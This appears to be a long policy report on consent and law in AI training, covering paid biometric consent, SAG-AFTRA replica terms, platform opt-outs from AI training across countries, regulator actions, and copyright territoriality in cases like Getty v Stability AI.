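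Medical research has faced this question for decades, because scientists pay people to take part in trials. A team led by Scott Halpern at the University of Pennsylvania tested it by offering patients different sums, up to $500, to join two real trials. In results published in 2021, the team found no sign that money made people overlook the risks or swayed poorer patients more than others.

This evidence weakens the claim that money clouds judgement, but it doesn't fully apply to data. An ethics committee limits the risks of a medical trial before anyone offers money for it. A patient can also form some idea of the risks from the doctor's explanation, while a person at an Orb cannot know what a company will do with her iris code in twenty years, and she cannot change her irises. The better objection to World is that it gave people too little information to weigh against the money.

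Aburili's reasoning goes further than that. She wrote that people might feel they had to agree to receive the reward, which is true of every paid recording. Taken literally, her reasoning would invalidate the consent of a woman in Nairobi who reads sentences aloud for an hourly fee. Nation interprets the ruling this way, saying it rejects "paid consent". But the order bans only consent that World induces with its cryptocurrency. Because World also broke the rules on information, specific consent and risk assessment, a later court could easily decide that payment alone would not have been enough to invalidate consent.

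A sensible middle position would distinguish paying people for their work from paying them for their data. The woman reading sentences is paid for an hour of work, whereas an iris scan takes a moment, so the $50 could only have been for the iris. Pay for time is also easier to reconcile with withdrawing consent, because she can have her recordings deleted and still keep the money for the hour she worked. No regulator has adopted this distinction as a rule, and some cases would be hard to classify, such as a voice recorded in five minutes and cloned for years.

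### What unionised performers won

Professional performers in the United States negotiated their conditions collectively. SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors and other media professionals, struck against video game companies for almost a year, partly over AI. Its members approved a new agreement in July 2025 with 95% in favour, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). The signatories include Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney.

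The SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement regulates digital replicas, meaning AI-generated versions of a performer's voice or likeness. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the employer must ask for consent in a clear, standalone document or in a rider that the performer signs separately. The document has to describe the use in reasonable detail, including whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will say things like racial slurs. For most uses, the employer cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer and has to ask later.

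Payment depends on use, so a studio that generates new dialogue with a replica of an actor's voice pays for each line of about ten words. Within 90 days of a game's release, the studio must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. The agreement runs until the end of October 2028.

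These terms are much more specific than any that Indian factory workers or Neon callers received. The buyer has to return for permission, and the performer gets a report to check the buyer's conduct against. The terms also answer the objection about payment, because a union bargained over the price and a performer can refuse a replica without losing the original job.

A separate SAG-AFTRA contract for independent games covers cases where a company fails or is sold. According to the union's guide, performers consent project by project, so a company that buys a replica along with a bankrupt studio's other assets has to ask the performer again. Build AI had no such duty to the Delhi tailors when it bought Egolab.

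The union also negotiated with the film and television studios in 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *Unpacking the 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) presents protections for replicas and synthetic performers as a main part of the deal. Synthetic performers are characters that AI generates without copying one particular actor.

### What a studio can do outside the agreement

A collective agreement binds the companies that sign it, for the work it covers. In the video game negotiations, the two sides disagreed about how far the agreement should reach. According to a March 2025 chart of their positions (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), the union wanted to protect every use of a replica "regardless of where or when" the original performance took place, while the employers wanted to protect only performances given after the agreement began. By May the union had moved towards the employers. SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison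 Chart* (2025) lists a tentative agreement that the AI terms would apply only from a future date, though each side reserved its position on which work the agreement has to cover.

The agreement itself also allows studios to build "independently created" replicas from recordings made outside it, or by typing a performer's name into a generative tool. Frankfurt Kurnit says studios still need consent in most cases, and the law firm alert Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) adds that the two sides can freely bargain over the pay. An actor with years of non-union recordings can therefore still refuse most uses but loses the fixed rates.

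A performer who has never worked under the agreement gets nothing from it. A studio that hires an actor in London, Manila or Warsaw through a local company can offer any contract that local law and the market allow. The union can discipline members who work without its contract, but it has no power over non-members abroad. During the American strike, British law prevented Equity, the UK performers' union, from calling a sympathy strike.

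There are few documented cases of studios using this route to avoid AI terms. In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA accused Formosa Interactive, a company that records game voices, of moving a game to a shell company and advertising only for non-union actors. Formosa denied wrongdoing. In 2025 two English-language actors in *Zenless Zone Zero*, by the Chinese developer HoYoverse, said the company had recast their roles after they declined to work without the union's strike-time AI protections. Both cases concern who got the work during a strike, and neither is evidence that a studio made replicas from cheaper foreign recordings. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such recordings, because only the studio knows which voices it used.

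In 2021 the Scottish voice artist Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a European speech technology company. In 2025 she learned that ScotRail was using an AI voice based on them for announcements on its trains. She said she had never knowingly agreed to this, while ReadSpeaker relied on its contract with her. A rule like SAG-AFTRA's, requiring the company to describe the use and ask for consent again, would have settled most of the argument in advance.

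### China's likeness law and its reach

Where there is no union agreement, performers depend on the law. The United States mostly leaves the protection of likeness to its states, and California and New York have both passed laws on contracts for digital replicas. China's Civil Code, a national law in force since 2021, bars making or using a person's image without consent, including by digital forgery, and extends similar protection to the voice.

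The Beijing Internet Court applied it in April 2024 to a voice artist named Yin, who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The media company passed the recordings to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. Yin later found the voice for sale in an app. The court held that owning the recordings did not include the right to turn the voice into an AI product without Yin's permission. The media company and the software firm had to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

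This protects Chinese performers better than many others, because buying their old recordings does not by itself give a buyer the right to clone them. Unusually, when someone infringes a person's likeness online, a Chinese court also applies the law of the place where the victim habitually lives, regardless of where the studio, recording session or server is.

An actor who lives in Shanghai can thus rely on Chinese law even if a foreign studio records her in Singapore and trains the model in the United States. She would still need a Chinese court to accept jurisdiction, and a judgment would be hard to collect if the studio had no assets in China. If an actor who lives in Kenya sued in the same court, the court would apply Kenyan law. A studio therefore cannot avoid a strong likeness law by recording the actor in another country, but it can hire actors who live in countries with weaker laws.

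## Do companies give users in different countries different choices about AI training?

Meta lets users in the European Union refuse to have their public Facebook and Instagram posts used for AI training, but it does not give users in the United States that choice. X and LinkedIn offer nearly the same opt-out setting everywhere, though LinkedIn began training on Europeans' data more than a year after it began with Americans'.

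These rollouts allow a natural comparison because the company and product stay the same while the law differs between countries. The comparison is imperfect because countries also differ in how much business the company does there and how active the regulator is.

### Three companies in five places

All three companies train on users' content by default. The table gives the key dates and how users can refuse. India represents countries without an active regulator, because its consent and penalty rules do not take effect until May 2027.

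| Place | Meta | X | LinkedIn | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Paused in June 2024, began on 27 May 2025; objection form | Began in May 2024; opt-out setting since July 2024 | Began on 3 November 2025; opt-out setting or form | Ireland's regulator intervened |
| UK | Paused in June 2024, went ahead after September 2024; objection form | Opt-out setting since July 2024 | Suspended in September 2024, began on 3 November 2025; opt-out setting | The UK regulator raised concerns |
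| Brazil | New policy on 26 June 2024, suspended on 2 July, allowed again on 30 August; objection form; under-18s excluded | Opt-out setting; under-18s excluded by an order of December 2024 | On by 2024; opt-out setting | Brazil's regulator issued orders to Meta and X |
| United States | On since 2023; no opt-out for a user's own posts | Opt-out setting since July 2024 | On by September 2024; opt-out setting | No general federal privacy law |
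| India | On; apparently no opt-out for a user's own posts | Opt-out setting since July 2024 | On by 2024; opt-out setting | Consent rules not yet in force |

Americans can ask Meta not to use information about them that comes from third parties, but AARP, an organisation for older Americans, warns that Meta does not guarantee it will agree. In October 2026, Cole tested how Meta decides who can object (*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, 2026). Her accounts were American, and the option did not appear when she connected from the United States. It appeared when she routed her connection through London or Belgium, but she was then blocked from the form, which was "only available to people in certain regions". Meta may be checking where someone opened their account as well as where they are.

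Some rich countries also lack this choice. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, a privacy director at Meta, confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used Australian adults' public posts going back to 2007 to train AI. Australians could not opt out, and Claybaugh said Meta gave Europeans that option in response to European law. Australia has had a privacy act since 1988 and has a regulator to enforce it. Artists in Latin America have also complained of unequal treatment. HOLO, citing a report by the journalist Lucila Pinto, quotes the policy analyst Agneris Sampieri as saying that "these platforms discriminate based on location".

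In July 2024, X said all users could control whether it trained on their public posts, TechSpot reported. But many learned about the training only when others noticed the new setting. In January 2026, the setting was still greyed out for some accounts. Roboin Blog (2026), a personal blog, cites a user who found that adding a date of birth to the account solves the problem.

### How Ireland's regulator changed the rollout

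Meta, X and LinkedIn all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises them for the whole EU. Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train AI on adults' public posts. In June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent, according to The Decoder's *X in the crosshairs of data protection advocates over AI training*. The DPC raised its own concerns, and Meta paused the plan that month. It also postponed its AI assistant in Europe, which launched there in March 2025.

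Meta returned with a new proposal after the European Data Protection Board published its opinion on AI models. Before training began on 27 May 2025, Meta notified all users, made the objection form easier to use, and gave people more time to object or make old posts private (DPC, 2025). Regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had warned users to object before that date (Euronews, 2025). Four days before the start, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

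noyb had wanted Meta to ask people first. Europeans got a better way to refuse instead. Meta's own case for the training, in Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), is that its AI will understand European cultures, languages and history better if it learns from European posts. That benefit is plausible, especially for smaller languages with little text online, but it doesn't explain why Meta should not ask.

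X began training before it gave Europeans any choice. It started using posts on 7 May 2024 and told Switzerland's regulator that it had introduced an opt-out on 16 July. (The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright dates the opt-out to 7 May, which conflicts with X's account.) Two consumer groups complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which went to the High Court in August. According to Kelly and O'Shea, X argued that it had a legitimate interest in using the data. X agreed in court to stop using EU users' posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September.

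noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries that August because, in its view, the DPC had gone after the missing opt-out without asking whether the training was lawful at all. The DPC opened an inquiry into that training in April 2025, which DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists among its new cases.

Fortune (2024) reported that LinkedIn had begun training on users' posts by default without telling them, but had left out EU members. In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to include them. Before starting in November, it agreed to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, filter out sensitive material such as trade union content, and exclude under-18s more reliably. European members therefore gave up less data than members elsewhere, even if they left the training setting on. The DPC (2025) stressed that it had "not approved, or found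 compliant" LinkedIn's training, but saw no need to intervene further at the time.

The DPC did most of this through negotiation. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process that lets the regulator influence products before they launch. Companies have good reasons to take part. The DPC has imposed 4.04 billion euros in fines since 2018, and these companies have European offices and revenue to lose, whereas Clearview had neither.

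Europeans can object to AI training, but this choice has limits. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, advised members in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to object before LinkedIn began training, because data cannot be removed from the system once the system has been trained on it. Norway's regulator said that users can opt out of Meta's training but that it is almost impossible for them to be sure the opt-out has worked, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

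By late 2026 the dispute had moved from public posts to AI agents, which act for users and may read their email and messages. In November X confirmed that it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. The DPC had asked X to stop, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which draws on Politico.

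On 4 December the DPC (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train on private messages reached through such agents and had now promised not to. It did not name the companies or say whether the promise covers users outside Europe. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, obtained a looser commitment from Meta, which agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme when it launched its agent Muse in Britain, according to the regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).

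### Brazil's order to Meta

Brazil offers the clearest evidence that enforcement changes what users get, because Meta improved its treatment of Brazilians within two months while the law stayed the same. Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, requires a lawful basis for using personal data, as the GDPR does. When Meta changed its policy in Brazil and the EU in June 2024, it notified EU users by email and in its apps. Brazilians could learn of the change only from Meta's privacy pages and had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*.

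Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta on 2 July to suspend the training at once. It doubted that legitimate interest could cover photos and posts that may reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality. It also thought that people who had posted for friends and family years earlier could not have expected this use, and that Meta had not shown how training on children's data served the children's best interests. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on 10 July the regulator kept the suspension because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or proof.

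Meta then produced a plan to notify users at least 30 days before the training began, reduce the steps needed to reach the form, and open the form to people who do not use its platforms. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, except for users under 18.

The threatened fine of 50,000 reais a day, or about 9,000 dollars, was too small to have moved Meta. The suspension mattered more, because Brazil has 102 million active Facebook users. Meta switched off some of its generative AI tools there during the dispute, so the regulator's firm stance left Brazilian users without them for a while, much as Europeans had to wait for the assistant.

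The ANPD did not settle whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for AI training. It is also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian posts before the order and, if so, what happened to that data.

X later faced similar demands. The ANPD had been investigating X's AI training since July 2024 (Ferreira, 2024, *Data protection*). On 13 December, the regulator gave X five days to stop using under-18s' data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* entry. The blog Brownpipe adds that the regulator objected to terms letting X use posts "for any purpose" and told the company to leave out private accounts.

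### When strict markets export their rules

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of strict EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". It happens only when the market is too large for companies to abandon and has a regulator with the staff and powers to enforce the rule. The rule must also cover something that cannot easily be moved elsewhere, such as users in Europe. Labelling work does not meet this condition, because a client can move a contract from Nairobi to Accra. Running separate versions for different countries must also cost more than applying the strict rule to everyone.

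Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide and another only in the EU. The EU required phones to use a standard charging port, and Apple put that port on new iPhones worldwide in 2023 because making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. The EU also required Apple to allow rival app stores, but Apple did so only for users in the EU, because software can check where a user is.

Let D be the cost of running separate versions and L what the company would lose by giving everyone the strict version. It has a financial reason to export the rule only if D is greater than L. For an opt-out from AI training, L is roughly

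N × q × v

where N is the number of users outside the strict market, q the share who would refuse, and v the value of one person's posts for training. Suppose a company has a billion such users, 5% would refuse, and each person's posts are worth ten cents. Then L is five million dollars. These numbers are invented, but D is surely far smaller, since Meta needs little more than a check on the user's region before it shows the form.

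A company can offer different choices in different countries and still train one model to sell everywhere. It can leave out the posts of Europeans who objected and keep everyone else's. A woman in Lyon who objected may therefore use an assistant trained on the posts of Australians who had no way to object. Offering different choices would become expensive only if a regulator could act against the finished model over how the company had treated people abroad.

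When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook reduced its exposure to European law by changing its terms to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one. Microsoft instead extended the GDPR's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. It had less to lose from letting customers control their data because it earns most of its money from paid software and services.

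X and LinkedIn are harder to explain, because they could also have limited their opt-outs to Europe. It may be that q is tiny. Few people change a default setting, so offering the opt-out to everyone loses the company little data and spares it some criticism. LinkedIn was probably not just extending a European feature, since Americans had the setting before the company began training on Europeans' data.

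In one case, Meta did change its plans worldwide. In October 2026 it announced new business account terms that would have let it train AI on content from websites linked to those accounts. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, reports that Meta first delayed the terms and dropped the word "train", then paused them for everyone in early November. By then, a Norwegian court had suspended the terms in a case that 180 media companies supported, and the UK's competition authority had said it would investigate.

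European law seems to have protected people elsewhere in this case, though the Norwegian ruling may not have been decisive, because journalists and small businesses in the United States were also protesting. Contract terms may also be harder to vary by country than a privacy form, because a business in Oslo may advertise in Chicago and link both accounts to the same website.

### How far data protection law has spread

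Countries can also adopt strict rules themselves, and most now have a data protection law. Graham Greenleaf, a legal scholar who has tracked these laws for many years, counted 172 countries with one in early 2025. The International Association of Privacy Professionals counted 144 that year because it uses a narrower definition.

Many of these laws borrow from Europe. In a study published in 2012, Greenleaf checked laws outside Europe for ten features that set the EU's earlier data protection directive apart from weaker international standards, and found that they had about seven on average. The study is evidence that countries have long copied European law, but it predates the GDPR and so doesn't measure how closely they follow the current version. Laws that resemble the GDPR can still differ from it on the most important points. Kenya's law copies much of the GDPR's structure but caps fines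 at the lower of two small amounts.

The best measurements of whether practice changed outside the EU come from websites. Christian Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months afterwards, recording which outside companies' technology each one loaded. They reported in 2022 that websites cut these connections substantially, including websites that the GDPR did not bind, which is evidence of a spillover. Some of this effect may not have lasted. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied 27,000 leading sites and found that the overall drop in such connections for EU visitors had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted for advertising technology, the category that regulators watched most closely.

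Jens Frankenreiter (2022) examined the privacy policies of several hundred popular American online services and found that many treated Europeans and Americans differently. This finding fits Meta's behaviour better than the website study. The operator of a small website may find it simplest to remove a tracker for everyone, while a large platform can easily maintain two sets of rules. None of these studies covers AI training.

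An active regulator seems to affect users' choices about AI training more than a statute modelled on the GDPR does. Hong Kong's privacy ordinance dates from the 1990s, but its regulator questioned LinkedIn in October 2024, and the company suspended training on Hong Kong users' data until November 2025, the same month it started training on EU users' data. Switzerland's regulator, the FDPIC, obtained details of X's training through an informal inquiry, and X named a representative in the country. The FDPIC concluded that X's opt-out satisfied Swiss law and that users were responsible for using it (*Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter*, 2025).

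Regulators also cooperate more than they used to. Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD (2025), reports that the Global Privacy Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution in 2025 that AI training must comply with data protection law. The assembly has more than 130 members, and some countries have several, so dozens of countries with a data protection law have no regulator in it. This suggests that countries have passed these laws faster than they have developed the means to enforce them, though it doesn't prove that the absent countries have no working regulator.

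India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act will leave Indians with less control over AI training than Europeans have, even once the Data Protection Board can impose penalties, because it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. The act gives the example of someone who blogs her views on social media. Indians who post publicly on Instagram will therefore have no right under the act to keep those posts out of AI training.

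## Can a developer escape copyright opt-outs by training in another country?

Copyright law is easier than privacy law to avoid by moving training abroad, because it depends on where the copying happens rather than where the owner lives. A developer can train a model in a country where opt-outs have no legal effect, then release it in one where they do. The release probably doesn't infringe copyright there unless the model itself contains copies of the works. The EU's AI Act tries to close this gap, but the sentence that addresses it most clearly is not binding.

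Training involves copying works when a crawler downloads them, when the developer stores them as a dataset, and when its computers repeatedly load them into memory. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, calls copyright law "inherently territorial", meaning each of these acts falls under the law of the country where it happens. A company in Paris that rents servers in Virginia therefore trains under American copyright law. French photographs in its dataset keep some protection there, since nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention and must protect foreign works as it protects its own. But American exceptions also apply to them.

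A photograph used to train a model can fall under the laws of several countries. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and downloaded pictures to check them against their captions. The model was probably trained in the United States. Copyright owners have sued in Hamburg over the downloads and in London over the finished model.

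### In the EU, silence counts as yes

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it automatically to find patterns and other information. Owners can refuse by expressly reserving their rights, and for works on the web they must do this in a machine-readable form. Research organisations can copy for scientific research even if the owner refuses.

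This opt-out regime treats silence as consent for commercial developers, whereas the GDPR does not accept silence as consent. A wedding photographer who has never heard of AI training has in effect permitted developers to train on their photos. Most online content carries no valid reservation of rights, according to the law firm REVERA's commentary *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

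Even when a copyright owner opts out, the opt-out may not be in a valid form. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg over a picture on a stock photo site whose terms forbade automated copying. In December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the appeal court held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not merely detect it. Kneschke had not shown that a sentence in ordinary English met this standard in 2021. Chatbots can now read terms of use easily, so the same sentence might count today. This affects a lot of material, since the audit of the CommonPool dataset found that about 60% of the samples from its 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

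Machine-readable refusals are usually written in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want crawlers to visit. Only the owner can edit it, so a photographer whose work appears on a newspaper's website depends on the newspaper to refuse for her.

### Where a refusal counts for less

Japan's copyright act has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, with no opt-out. The act makes an exception for copying that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, but the government's culture agency took the view in its 2024 guidance that an owner's objection is not enough to trigger it. Blocking crawlers may help trigger it if the owner plans to sell the same material as a dataset. Singapore's 2021 act goes further by voiding contract terms that forbid such analysis. A "no AI training" clause on an open website therefore doesn't work in Singapore, though a paywall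 still does because the developer needs lawful access.

American law has no opt-out either, and whether a developer needs permission depends on fair use, a flexible defence based on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the owner's market. The Supreme Court wrote in 1994 that being refused permission does not count against fair use. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that two lower courts have found that training can qualify. However, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld a ruling in September against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from Westlaw. Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, had refused Ross a licence, but the trial judge gave most weight to Ross building a competitor.

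The UK is stricter on paper than any of these places. Its exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains there needs a licence even if the copyright holder has not opted out.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, tested that strict law in 2023 by suing Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. It claimed that Stability had copied millions of its images for training. To win that claim, Getty had to prove that the copying took place in the UK. By the trial in June 2025, it accepted that there was no evidence of this and abandoned the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that the judge saw evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States.

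Getty's training claim therefore failed because of where the computers were. No English court has decided whether the same training would have been illegal in London, and the judge, Joanna Smith, stated in a later order that she had not ruled on the question. Getty has also sued Stability in California, where the outcome may depend on fair use.

Getty's main remaining copyright claim in London was about imports. It is illegal to import an "infringing copy" into the UK if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that this includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Pirated DVDs from a foreign factory are an obvious example. Getty argued that Stability's model was also an infringing copy, wherever it was trained, because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

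Smith agreed with much of this in November 2025. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that she accepted that an "article" can be intangible. According to Paul, Weiss, she also found that offering the model for download in the UK amounted to importing it, and that Stability would have had the required knowledge. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the finished weights contain none of the pictures. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her calling Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived". On her reading, the law bars importing pirated copies but allows importing a model trained on them.

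Smith allowed Getty to appeal on this point in December 2025 because of its "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). She did not let Stability appeal a narrower finding that some generated images had infringed Getty's trade marks by showing its watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the November hearing in the Court of Appeal. No judgment appears to have been published yet.

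If Getty wins, training abroad would be a much weaker defence for companies whose models people can download in Britain. The ruling would probably have less effect on chatbots and image generators that run on servers abroad, because their weights never enter the country.

In TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz calls it "extremely ironic" that Britain's copyright exception is so narrow that developers train elsewhere, leaving British owners with nobody to sue for the training. He suggests that a broader exception would bring training, and therefore lawsuits, to the UK. It probably would bring training there, but it would also make most of that training lawful. Owners who had properly reserved their rights would benefit most.

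### Munich's answer on memorised works

A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the words of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying under EU law. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because storing a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it.

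If a model contains a copy of a work, everyone who installs it on a server in Frankfurt makes another copy in Germany, even if the developer trained it in Texas. The protection is narrow, though. Models tend to memorise material that appears many times in their training data, such as a hit song. A picture that appeared once on a photographer's website will usually leave no recoverable copy, so this ruling does little to protect her.

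The two courts may disagree less than the headlines suggested. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store its images, while GEMA presented lyrics that the model had reproduced nearly verbatim. An English judge with the same evidence as the Munich court might have reached a different result.

### The first case at the EU's Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first case on generative AI began when Like Company, which publishes a local news site, sued Google's Irish subsidiary over training and over its chatbot's answer to a question about a Hungarian singer's plan to release dolphins into Lake Balaton. At the hearing in March 2026, Google argued that Hungarian law did not apply where it had trained the model, according to *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026).

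Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on the case, gave his opinion on 3 November. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice to reject the two questions on training. He sees no proof that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and press publishers' special right covers only "online use", which in his view does not include training.

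Advocate General Szpunar thinks training involves copying that the exception for text and data mining will usually permit, as long as the developer has lawful access and avoids obvious pirate sites, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, their judgment will leave open whether EU copyright law can protect owners against training outside the EU. However, he concluded that EU law can apply to a chatbot that fetches news articles live to answer a question, and that this may infringe publishers' rights. The case is still under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

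### The AI Act's copyright policy

The EU's AI Act sets a condition for selling in Europe rather than extending copyright law to foreign copying. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs under the 2019 directive. Article 2 applies the act to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

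Neither article mentions where training takes place. Only recital 106, part of the act's introductory text, extends the duty to providers "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. It is meant to stop developers gaining an advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere, which MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes as preventing regulatory arbitrage. A recital can help a court interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself.

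This leaves room for a narrow reading, under which the article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Virginia, so the policy need not cover training there. According to MLex, Quintais thinks the recital adds more confusion than clarity. Rosati (2026), in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, argues that the duty applies wherever the training happened and that applying it this way is not extraterritorial.

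Rosati's reading seems the better one. The article names opt-outs separately, and the duty would have little effect if it covered only models trained in Europe, since companies train most of the largest ones elsewhere. The recital also supports her reading, and the EU's judges often use recitals to settle an ambiguous text. But no court has ruled on the question, and a company facing a large fine would have a serious argument against her reading.

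A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and other common machine-readable signals, and not to get around paywalls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies outside the code must still show that they meet the duty in Article 53 some other way. The code's promises on opt-outs cover crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, so they offer weaker protection when a developer buys a ready-made dataset from a collector in another country.

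The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Taking a model off the EU market is easier to enforce than the fines against Clearview, because the Commission doesn't need an American court's help.

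It does much less for an individual owner. Under another recital, the Commission's AI Office is not meant to check training data work by work, so it reviews the policy, not one photographer's pictures. The act gives the photographer no right to compensation, and there is no public sign that the Commission has penalised anyone for ignoring opt-outs.

### Does the act export EU copyright?

Critics object that the EU is imposing its copyright rules on other countries. Suppose a developer in Tokyo trains a model on Japanese newspapers, as Japanese law allows. If it wants to sell the model in Portugal, the broad reading of the EU's AI Act requires it to leave out every newspaper that has blocked its crawler. Through the Brussels effect, the European rule would probably shape the model sold in Japan as well, even though Japan's parliament chose a different balance between authors and developers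 and Japanese voters have no say in EU law.

The usual answer is that nobody has to sell in Portugal, and that every country sets conditions on imports. Most of these conditions concern the product itself, such as the paint on a toy, but some concern how it was produced. The EU bans imports of illegally caught fish, for example. A rule on opt-outs is of this second kind, because nobody can tell by looking at a model whether its developer respected them. The harder problem is that the fish were caught in breach of a rule that applied where the boat was, whereas the Tokyo developer obeyed the law where it trained.

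### Has anyone moved training to avoid opt-outs?

There is no public evidence that any developer chose where to train because of copyright law. New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* concludes from the Getty ruling that training abroad may avoid liability if the model stores no copies, but this does not prove that Stability or anyone else trained in the United States to avoid liability. Stability rented computing power from Amazon, whose American data centres were an ordinary choice for a young company that needed thousands of chips.

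Copyright law also explains developers' choice of country less well than the supply of chips, electricity and engineers does. A developer who wanted to avoid opt-outs would do best in Japan or Singapore, where the statutes are clear. But most of the largest training runs take place in the United States, where copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits and damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 per work.

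Governments nevertheless act as if developers will move. In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for AI training, with an opt-out for rights holders, partly so that companies would develop leading models in the UK. Technology companies encourage this belief, but they benefit from looser rules and would encourage it whether or not they meant to leave.

Better evidence would be a company's internal comparison of possible sites, or a training run that moved after a court ruling. Companies rarely publish where they train their models, and the data summary required by the AI Act covers the sources of the data rather than the location of training. Getty spent more than two years in litigation against a London company and still could not show that any training had happened in Britain. A photographer with a few hundred pictures online has almost no chance of finding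 out where a model was trained.

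## Do supply chain laws reach data work?

Supply chain laws require large companies to know their suppliers and look into how they treat people. That duty matters in data work because a woman who rates chatbot answers in Manila has little chance of learning whose model she is training. The main European laws cover purchased services as well as goods, so they can reach data work. But many AI companies are too small to fall under them. The companies that are covered mostly have to look for harm and try to stop it, and the laws rarely give workers a claim for money.

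### How due diligence works

Due diligence is a company's duty to find, prevent and remedy harm in its own operations and among its suppliers. The fullest version of this duty is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which member states must apply from July 2029.

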